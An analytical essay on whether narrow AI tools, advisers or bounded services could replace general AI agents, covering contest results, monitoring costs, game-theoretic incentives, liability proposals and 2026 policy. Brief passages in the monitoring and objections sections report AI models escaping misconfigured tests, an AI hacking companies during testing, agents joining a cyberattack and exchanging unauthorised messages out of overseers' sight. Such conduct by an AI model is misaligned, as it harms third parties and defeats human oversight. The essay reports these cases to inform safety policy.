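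AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved by playing. According to Gwern, playing took it from professional to superhuman strength because it could explore positions that had never come up in human games.

The argument is right about learning, but its sense of "agency" is very broad. A network that selects which parts of a photograph to examine has no power over anything outside the computer. AlphaGo acted and pursued a goal, but only on a Go board. Even the laboratory can keep nearly all of its gain if a tool AI recommends each temperature and a technician runs the test. The tool would fall behind an agent only if the search needed thousands of quick experiments, because the technician would again be the bottleneck.

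Capability conflicts with safety when a system learns from its effects on people. Gwern's example is YouTube, which went from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to training its recommendations by reinforcement learning. The lead researcher called the change the largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". A predictor like Scientist AI could not make this gain, because its training rules out rewarding it for the effects of its outputs.

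Language models provide evidence for both sides. They learned most of their breadth by predicting text, but reinforcement learning then made them much better at hard problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the ratings of OpenAI's models on Codeforces, a programming contest website. GPT-4o, which had no special training in reasoning, scored 808, better than 11% of competitors. The reasoning model o1 scored 1,673, better than 89%, and its successor o3 scored 2,724, better than 99.8%. During training, o3 also learned to check its fast programs by writing slow, simple ones and comparing the answers.

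A model can acquire some of this ability by imitation. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes training a small model on 1.2 million solutions, with reasoning, written by a stronger model. The small model's score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Reinforcement learning then added only 1.8 percentage points. A predictor might therefore get much of an agent's skill without itself being trained on results. However, somebody would still have to build the stronger model, and a model that imitates an agent's reasoning might also imitate its aims.

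### The proof that an agent is never worse

Gwern also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so any strategy open to a tool is also open to an agent. The best agent must therefore perform at least as well as the best tool:

Best performance among agents ≥ best performance among tools

Gwern's conditions are that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and looks far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments.

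The proof is valid, but "performance" here means success at the task and leaves out harm. The same reasoning gives a second result that is just as trivial:

Worst harm among agents ≥ worst harm among tools

An agent has options that a narrow or non-agentic system lacks, including damaging ones, so it can do more good but also more harm. Which of these matters more depends on how reliably developers can build agents that come close to the best case.

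Suppose the insurer earns $12 per claim with an agent and $9 with an adviser, because the adviser requires paid reviewers. One claim in 100,000 leads to a disastrous error, such as a mass release of medical records, and the adviser's reviewers stop half of these. If a disaster costs $1 million, the expected harm per claim is $10 with the agent and $5 with the adviser. Subtracting this harm leaves $2 per claim with the agent and $4 with the adviser. The two break even when a disaster costs $600,000. Below that, the agent is the better choice, as long as the cost includes losses that fall on other people.

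The first inequality would hold again if the definition of performance included harm, because the best agent would then stop acting whenever acting was too dangerous. But that agent would have to recognise every serious harm and give it the right weight, and if developers could reliably build such an agent, nobody would need to replace it with narrow or non-agentic AI.

### General systems in mathematics and programming

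Contests are better evidence than the proof, and in mathematics general systems have overtaken specialised ones. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, reaching the silver-medal standard. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The two systems needed up to several days of computing, and the problems had to be translated into formal language, according to Notebookcheck's *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

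A year later, a version of Google's general language model Gemini scored 35 points, enough for gold. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that it worked in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit. An OpenAI model solved the same five problems. "General" needs some qualification, since the programmer Simon Willison, in a 2025 post on the Gemini result, called Google's entry a custom research model. But unlike AlphaProof, it was a language model with broad training.

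In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. An internal system had proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean. TechSpot reported that month that about 10,000 agents had worked on the proof for 88 hours.

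That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent. A person who spent just one minute reviewing each hour of it would need more than seven working years. No tool AI whose user approved each step could have done this. Nobody had to read it all to trust the result, though, because a computer could check the finished proof. (The check covers only the proof, so it wouldn't reveal anything else that the agents had done along the way.)

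OpenAI made a more direct comparison in programming. For the 2024 IOI, it built o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on code and a procedure hand-designed for the contest. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped them by how they behaved on test inputs, and chose up to 50 to submit. It scored 213 points out of 600, while 50 random submissions would have scored about 156. The later o3 had no procedure designed for the contest. From about 1,000 solutions per problem, OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. They scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

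The specialisation raised o1's Codeforces rating from 1,673 to 2,214. The next general model made it obsolete, but that model also had much more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality. It does show that a company that invests in a specialised system risks finding a year later that a general one is better.

### Where specialised systems win

In some fields, general models have not caught up with narrow ones. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, was trained on about four decades of past weather. In results published in 2024, it beat the leading European ensemble forecast on 97% of 1,320 measures. It produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip, while the conventional system takes hours on a supercomputer. The European weather centre has run its own AI model alongside its conventional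 one since February 2025.

These comparisons are with older scientific methods, not general AI, but general agents usually call a specialised model when they need a protein structure or a weather forecast. The specialised models' advantage seems likely to last longer than o1-ioi's did. Protein structures and weather records are mostly numbers, and the models' outputs have a fixed form, so broad knowledge of human writing adds little.

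Specialisation also still helps in programming. Ficek and colleagues ran a specialised system on the 2026 IOI problems under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, though not as an official entrant. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. This is only weak support for substitution, because the team built the system by further training a general model with 550 billion parameters, and it may keep most of that model's other abilities.

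Their small model is more relevant to cost. It uses 3 billion parameters for each word it generates, whereas the large general model from the same family uses 55 billion, so it needs roughly an eighteenth of the computation. The table shows the share of points or problems each won with a single attempt per problem:

| Test | Small specialised model | Large general model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | 48.5% | 45.5% |
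| Collegiate programming finals (ICPC) 2025 | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 71.6% | 72.6% |

The small model roughly matched the large one but did worse than the best. GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, scored 66.0% on the IOI problems without this specialised training.

Most work is much easier than an olympiad. People often ask chat systems for simple facts, summaries or ideas, and many of these requests don't need the most capable model. Suppose the insurer receives a million requests a month, 80% of them routine, and that a request costs 1 cent with a small model and 10 cents with a general agent. If the agent gets only the difficult requests, the monthly bill falls from $100,000 to $28,000.

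For requests like these, substitution has enough practical benefits that it hardly needs a safety argument. But it may reduce the danger by much less than 80%, because the requests that remain with the agent need planning and action, and so probably account for most of the danger.

### Many services instead of one agent

A collection of limited systems might be able to do everything a general agent can. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability. Many bounded services could together supply general capability, provided that one of them developed new services. If a hospital started using a new kind of scanner, for instance, that service would build and test a model to read its images. Drexler concluded that self-modifying general agents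 "offer no compelling value".

At the insurer, one service might read the documents, another estimate the repairs, a third look for fraud and a fourth draft the letter. Engineers could test each one separately, limit the information it receives and have competing versions check each other. Drexler also expected that optimising a system for a bounded task would make it more focused, since it would have no resources to spare for anything else. Some of the services could be agents with bounded tasks, so the proposal restricts goals and breadth more than it restricts action.

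The researcher Richard Ngo thought it would be hard to replace general agents with narrower AI services and stay competitive. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), named after Drexler's term "comprehensive AI services", he argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something as good as a unified agent.

Ngo argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. When he wrote about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went. Insurance claims may be hard to divide too. If a neighbour's building work has flooded a house, the repair estimate, the suspicion of fraud and the wording of the letter may all depend on the same disputed facts. A service to coordinate the narrow ones would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out long plans, so it might be the kind of general agent that the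 design was meant to avoid.

The programming contest results offer some support for Ngo. The o1-ioi system worked on each part of a problem separately, while o3 saw the whole problem and did better with far fewer candidate programs. Ficek and colleagues also showed their models all the parts at once and let them decide which to work on. They report needing substantially fewer attempts than earlier systems that split the problems up. These systems also differed in other ways, and a contest problem is much more compact than a company's work, but human-designed divisions do seem to have become a handicap.

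Drexler warned that services could help people build dangerous agents, give bad actors more power, and behave like an agent when connected. He never claimed they would be safe by default. He also thought that people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it. Four years later, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that his model fitted reality quite well, even though language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated.

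By 2026 he was about half right. Companies do sell AI as many separate products, and agents pass work to specialised tools. But most of the widely used agents in the AI Agent Index run on a few families of general models, which is closer to what Ngo expected.

### What it costs to keep agents

The comparison so far has left out the human time needed to monitor the agent. Suppose the insurer's agent takes 50 actions per claim and an automatic monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 40% of claims will then raise at least one false alarm, and the average across all claims will be half an alarm. If a person takes five minutes to deal with each alarm, the agent uses 2.5 minutes of human time per claim, compared with six for the adviser.

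By Amdahl's law, the agent can be at most 2.4 times faster than the adviser with these alarms, whereas an agent with no supervision would have no such limit. The insurer could raise this limit by making the monitor less sensitive, but then more harmful actions would get through.

Investigating incidents involving general agents also takes work. After Claude models got out of misconfigured tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May 2026. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by the most capable models.

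A large developer can spread such costs over millions of customers. If searching a transcript costs a tenth of a cent, searching 481 million costs $481,000, which is very little per customer. The cost to the companies that Gemini hacked doesn't shrink this way, and neither does the insurer's cost of supervising its own agent.

Delay can be more expensive than monitoring. Suppose the insurer could start using an adviser today but needs three months to check that an agent is secure. If the adviser is worth $9 per claim and the agent $12, the agent's total value takes a year to match the adviser's. If a new version arrives every year and the insurer can't use any agent during each three-month check, the agent's total never exceeds the adviser's.

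LawAI argues that companies should stop making more powerful models for now, because nobody knows how to reliably control the most capable ones. Such a pause would hold back customers who only want advice as well as those who want agents, since the best AI advisers and agents run on the same general models. It would have little effect on a hospital that uses a specialised model to read scans.

### Cheap and expensive cases

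The cost of substitution depends mainly on how broad the task is, how quickly someone has to act, and whether a person or a machine can check the result. The table gives rough judgements for 2026:

| Task | Most practical substitute | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures, weather forecasts | Narrow passive model | Nothing. It is usually better and cheaper than a general model. |
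| Simple questions, summaries, standard letters | Small specialised model | Very little, and it often saves money. |
| Drug development, bridge design | Adviser | Days or weeks in a project that takes years. |
| Insurance claims, loan applications | Adviser | Reviewers' wages, which are easier to justify when the stakes are high. |
| Share trading, balancing a power grid | Narrow agent with fixed limits | Little ability, but some flexibility in unusual conditions. An adviser would be too slow. |
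| Research mathematics | Specialised prover | A lot, judging by results since 2025. |
| Long software projects, work across several fields | Adviser | Most of the speed, and probably some quality. |

Substitution is most awkward in software, where it sacrifices a lot of capability and speed and where agents are most commonly used. Approving a plan takes a programmer much less time than approving every command. If an agent then works alone for five hours, ten minutes spent reading its plan adds only about 3% to the total time. But the programmer is still using a general agent, which may depart from the plan as soon as it runs into an obstacle.

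## Who would have to substitute, and what would make them do it

An organisation that gives up a general agent loses capability and speed, while much of the benefit goes to other people. If an insurer avoids leaking a million medical records, for example, the patients gain most, and they don't pay the insurer for it. Showing that a substitute is safer may therefore not persuade anyone to switch. What would persuade them depends on whether they are buying software for one job, deciding what to develop, or making rules for every developer.

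### What buyers, developers and governments can achieve

A buyer can choose narrow AI without anyone else's agreement. A hospital that wants help reading scans can buy a model trained only on scans, and its patients benefit whatever other hospitals do. Many buyers will do this just to save money. But one hospital's choice has almost no effect on what developers build. A national health service could influence developers more by promising to buy narrow systems in bulk.

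A developer that stops selling general agents can't stop its customers from switching to a rival's. Suppose it has 20% of the market and three-quarters of its customers switch. Total use of agents then falls by only 5%, and the rival has more money to build its next version. The developer still achieves something, because it no longer helps make agents more capable. If it stays in business, it also shows other companies that they could afford to do the same.

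If a rule binds all developers, customers can't switch to a lawful competitor that still sells general agents, and no developer falls behind by obeying it. But such a rule is by far the hardest option to bring about, because it requires legislation, a workable definition of what is forbidden, inspectors and, since companies sell AI across borders, probably the cooperation of several governments.

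### Two firms and a penalty

Suppose two firms each decide whether to develop narrow systems or general agents. The table gives invented figures for one firm's annual profit, in billions of dollars.

| | Rival stays narrow | Rival goes general |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays narrow | 10 | 1 |
| Firm goes general | 13 | 6 |

If the rival stays narrow, going general raises the firm's profit from 10 to 13. If the rival goes general, going general too raises it from 1 to 6. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which going general is more profitable whatever the rival does, so both do it and earn 6 each, although they could have earned 10 each by staying narrow.

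People inside the industry describe something similar. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, writes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, which he calls a collective action problem.

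A law could change the firms' choice by making them liable for deploying a general agent. If the expected cost of that liability is L, a firm that deploys one earns 13 − L when its rival stays narrow and 6 − L when its rival also deploys one. Staying narrow is better against a narrow rival if L is above 3, and against either kind of rival if L is above 5. With L at 6, both firms stay narrow and earn 10 each, and neither incurs the liability.

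A penalty between 3 and 5 is much less reliable, because each firm then does best by copying the other. If L is 4, two firms selling narrow AI earn 10 each, and neither would switch alone because its profit would fall to 9. But two firms already selling general agents earn 2 each, and either would earn only 1 if it gave them up alone. The leading developers were already selling general agents by 2026, so a moderate penalty might raise their costs without changing what they sell.

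Liability also deters very large harms poorly, because a firm can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a firm is worth $300 billion and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing damage far beyond that. The firm's expected payment is at most $3 billion a year, which is below the $5 billion threshold however bad the damage would be. Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer that had to cover $600 billion would charge at least $6 billion a year, and the firm would pay this before anything went wrong. If no insurer would offer cover, the requirement would amount to a ban.

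The firms might also agree to stay narrow without any law. A firm that breaks the agreement gains $3 billion in the first year, but once its rival follows, it earns $4 billion less each year than if both had kept to it. The agreement could last if each firm quickly noticed cheating and neither thought a one-year lead would decide the contest. Many AI developers seem to think a lead would be decisive, which makes promises between them fragile.

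### Why partial substitution may not prevent a catastrophe

Everyday harms from agents fall roughly in proportion to how much the agents are used. Suppose ten developers each have agents that mistakenly delete the files of 1,000 customers a year. If five of the developers switch to systems that can't delete files, and their customers stay with them, the number of customers affected each year falls from 10,000 to 5,000.

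Catastrophes are different, because one may be enough to ruin everything. Suppose each of the ten developers independently has a 30% chance of causing one. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If five of them gave up their agents, the chance would still be about 83%.

This result depends on the 30% figure, which is invented. Partial substitution helps much more if each developer is fairly safe:

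| Chance for each developer | Total risk with ten | Total risk with five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 83% |
| 5% | 40% | 23% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 4.9% |

The benefit of partial substitution also depends on whether the developers' risks are independent. If general agents are controllable for everyone or uncontrollable for everyone, the total risk is 30% whether ten developers build them, or five, or one. Partial substitution would then achieve nothing, because the risk would fall only when the last developer stopped. This helps explain why people who think the danger is large usually ask for rules that cover everyone, while people worried about smaller harms such as deleted files can reasonably settle for persuading one company at a time.

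### Aguirre's caps and liability

Aguirre has proposed one of the most detailed plans for steering developers towards substitutes. It combines limits on computation with liability that rises as a system becomes more autonomous, general and intelligent at once.

The limits would start at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. Aguirre equates the second figure to the capacity of roughly 100,000 of the AI chips common in early 2025. He chose computation because regulators can measure it and only a few companies make the chips. Manufacturers could also build in locks that stop a chip from working unless its permission is regularly renewed, much as a phone company can disable a stolen phone.

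These caps restrict size rather than agency. Aguirre set the training cap above every system that existed in March 2025, so it would have blocked larger successors but left existing agents on sale. He also concedes that computation is a rough proxy for risk. According to a study he cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If general AI improved at the same rate, a system that took 10²⁷ operations to train would take only about 10²⁵ five years later, and regulators would have to lower the cap a hundredfold to keep blocking it.

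The liability rules favour substitutes more directly. The developer of a highly autonomous, general and capable system would be strictly liable and would pay for any harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. But a developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. In the two-firm example, this would put the penalty on general agents and not on narrow systems.

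Aguirre would later add regulation in tiers:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one of them, such as AlphaFold | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | A stricter safety case, with a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
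| Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre partly anticipates wrapping. To count as passive, a system must be very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification", which would exclude a capable chat model that a short program could turn into an agent. Yet he lists GPT-4, which AutoGPT had wrapped in 2023, as lacking strong autonomy. This is defensible because AutoGPT worked badly. But a better scaffold could move the same model into a higher tier without retraining, so regulators would have to keep reassessing it.

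Under his accounting rules, if a large model supplies training data for a small one, the large model's computation counts towards the small one's total. This stops firms from avoiding the cap by copying a huge model into a small one. But it would also count against the small programming model described earlier, which learned from a stronger model's solutions. To get lighter treatment, its developer would have to prove that the model was narrow.

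### Proposals that limit agents

Other proposals would restrict agents without requiring anyone to replace them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems into five levels and opposes only the fifth, at which the model writes and runs new code. At the lowest level, a program displays a model's output. At the fourth, the model decides which of its available functions to use and when to stop.

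Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous systems because people keep some control over them. They argue that developers of systems at the first four levels control which functions exist and can, for example, leave out any means of contacting strangers. A system that writes its own code could create that ability for itself. But a fourth-level system is still an agent and could do a lot of damage with the functions it has, so they are asking for a limit on agents rather than a substitute for them.

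Mitchell and colleagues base their case on a review of research and product marketing, and they don't compare accident rates. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other systems. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit. That conclusion was easier to defend in February 2025 than it is now that coding agents routinely write and run programs.

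An October 2025 statement, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

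The institute presents AI tools as a better way to solve the world's problems, but the statement doesn't require anyone to build or use them. In the hierarchy of controls, the ban would count as elimination at the design stage, and it wouldn't affect agents already in use.

In autumn 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio asked governments to license the most advanced AI, require liability insurance, and make developers show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. In October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged researchers to quit the leading developers and invited them to join efforts such as LawZero.

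These rules would apply to any advanced system, agent or not. They could still encourage substitution, because a developer might find it easier to prove that a predictor without goals is safe than that an agent is. Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that dangerous behaviour could grow more severe with capability unless developers change how they train their most advanced models. That is closer to a call for substitution, although Lu and Bengio describe using LawZero's predictor mainly to supervise agents.

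### Microsoft's plan for domain-specific systems

Microsoft has come closer than most large developers to endorsing substitution. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a plan for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that mostly specialise in one domain and have real limits on their autonomy. He argued that such systems are easier to contain and to align with human interests. A month later he promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025).

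Suleyman's main example was MAI-DxO, a medical system that correctly diagnosed 85% of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for the best doctors. Its task is narrow, but it works by coordinating general language models. Another of his examples was an AI companion that would help everyone learn and be productive, and it is hard to see how such a product could be narrow.

Microsoft's later products are also mixed. TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* (2026) describes seven new models, including some for fairly narrow tasks such as images, voice and transcription, but also a reasoning model and a coding model. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), the original plan was a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in the race to build artificial general intelligence. A company can narrow some products and still pursue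 that goal by making its general models stronger.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft requires Microsoft's models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people understand, and to treat any violation as a failure, even if they complete the task. Suleyman said the company would use the code to train its models after six weeks of public comment. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page code should guide development from 2027.

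The code is a safeguard because it concerns how a capable model behaves, without removing any of its abilities. If the training failed, the model would still be general. Suleyman's 2025 plan would do better on this test, but only for products that Microsoft builds from narrow models.

### Objections to making developers substitute

The most common objection is that rivals abroad would keep developing general agents. In the two-firm example, suppose the firms are in different countries and only one country imposes a liability of 6. The firm in that country stays narrow and earns 1, while its foreign rival goes general and earns 13. Without the law, both would have earned 6. The law leaves the world with one fewer developer of general agents, but the country that passed it gets the worst result in the table.

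A country could impose liability on anyone who sells a general agent there, even if they developed it abroad. This would protect the home market, but it wouldn't stop a rival from gaining a military or scientific lead. Aguirre therefore wants an international agreement that includes the United States and China. American companies would pause first and could resume if other countries refused to join. He thinks governments could enforce the agreement through the chip supply chain, because a single company makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips.

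Past cases give limited reason to expect countries to hold back. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan collapsed within a year because, as Bengio puts it, neither side would leave the race first. Aguirre replies that militaries have chosen not to create cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though he admits that attempts to stop major powers from developing technologies they strongly want have a poor record.

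Bengio rejects the argument about China because he thinks neither country is ready to build such AI safely. This is a good answer for anyone who expects the winner to lose control of its own system, but it is much less persuasive to someone who thinks the winner would probably keep control, because a rival's lead would then be a threat.

Firms could also exploit vague definitions. Mitchell and colleagues found companies using "agent" for everything from a system that gives a single reply to one that handles a customer's problem in many steps. A developer could fine-tune a general model on contracts and call it narrow, though regulators could detect this by inspecting the model's training history. A developer could also sell a "passive" model while a partner sold the scaffold that turns it into an agent. Aguirre would make the companies behind a system jointly liable, so a victim could claim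 from either. A cap on computing power is harder to dispute than a definition of agency, but computing power is a much less direct measure of the hazard.

Substitution also delays benefits. Aguirre acknowledges as a real drawback that some cures would arrive later. Suppose a year without general agents delays treatments that would have saved a million lives. That is about 1 in 8,000 of the people alive today, so counting only them, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.0125 percentage points. That threshold is low for anyone who takes the risk seriously. But if developers elsewhere carried on building general agents, the million people might die without any reduction in the risk.

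Some people would lose more than others. Mitchell and colleagues note that AI can offer more assistance as it becomes more autonomous. Someone who can't use a keyboard, for example, may get little help from an AI that gives advice but doesn't operate the computer for them.

The last objection is that defenders need agents because attackers will use them. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A security team that approved each countermeasure by hand might be far too slow against such an attack. People can also miss warnings. Lu and Bengio report that OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised messages between agents in late May, but the company didn't begin a broader investigation until an alert from its security monitoring on 19 July.

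Much of this defensive work is narrow, however. A system that watches network traffic, cuts suspicious connections and installs approved patches doesn't need to be able to write essays or negotiate. General agents probably have a bigger advantage in finding unknown flaws in unfamiliar software. A government could license a few trusted organisations to use them for this, but some of the most hazardous systems would remain in use, and attackers might steal them.

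### What the law required by December 2026

Some safety laws explicitly require substitution. Under the EU's 2004 directive on carcinogens at work, for instance, employers must replace a carcinogen with something less dangerous wherever this is technically possible. No equivalent law for general AI agents appears to have been in force by early December 2026.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some practices and regulates others according to their risk. Narrow models are not automatically exempt, and one that reads hospital scans can face strict rules because of its use. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses, but a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later. Developers have a slight incentive under the Act to build narrow models, because developers of general-purpose models have extra duties that the developer of a protein model, for example,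 does not. Aguirre criticises the Act for exempting military AI and for not treating artificial general intelligence as an unacceptable risk.

Ordinary liability law may also favour substitutes a little. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented an injury, and a victim's lawyer could argue that an adviser was a reasonable alternative to an agent. The developer would probably answer that an adviser is a different product. In the EU, a new product liability directive is due to cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people won't have to prove negligence, but they will have to show that the product was defective, and the directive has no special rule for agents.

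Public funding is a more direct reward. Paying the two firms to stay with narrow AI could change their decisions just as a penalty would, but each firm would have to receive more than $5 billion a year, at taxpayers' expense. The C$300 million that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero is much smaller, and it pays for research into a substitute without requiring any company to give up an agent.
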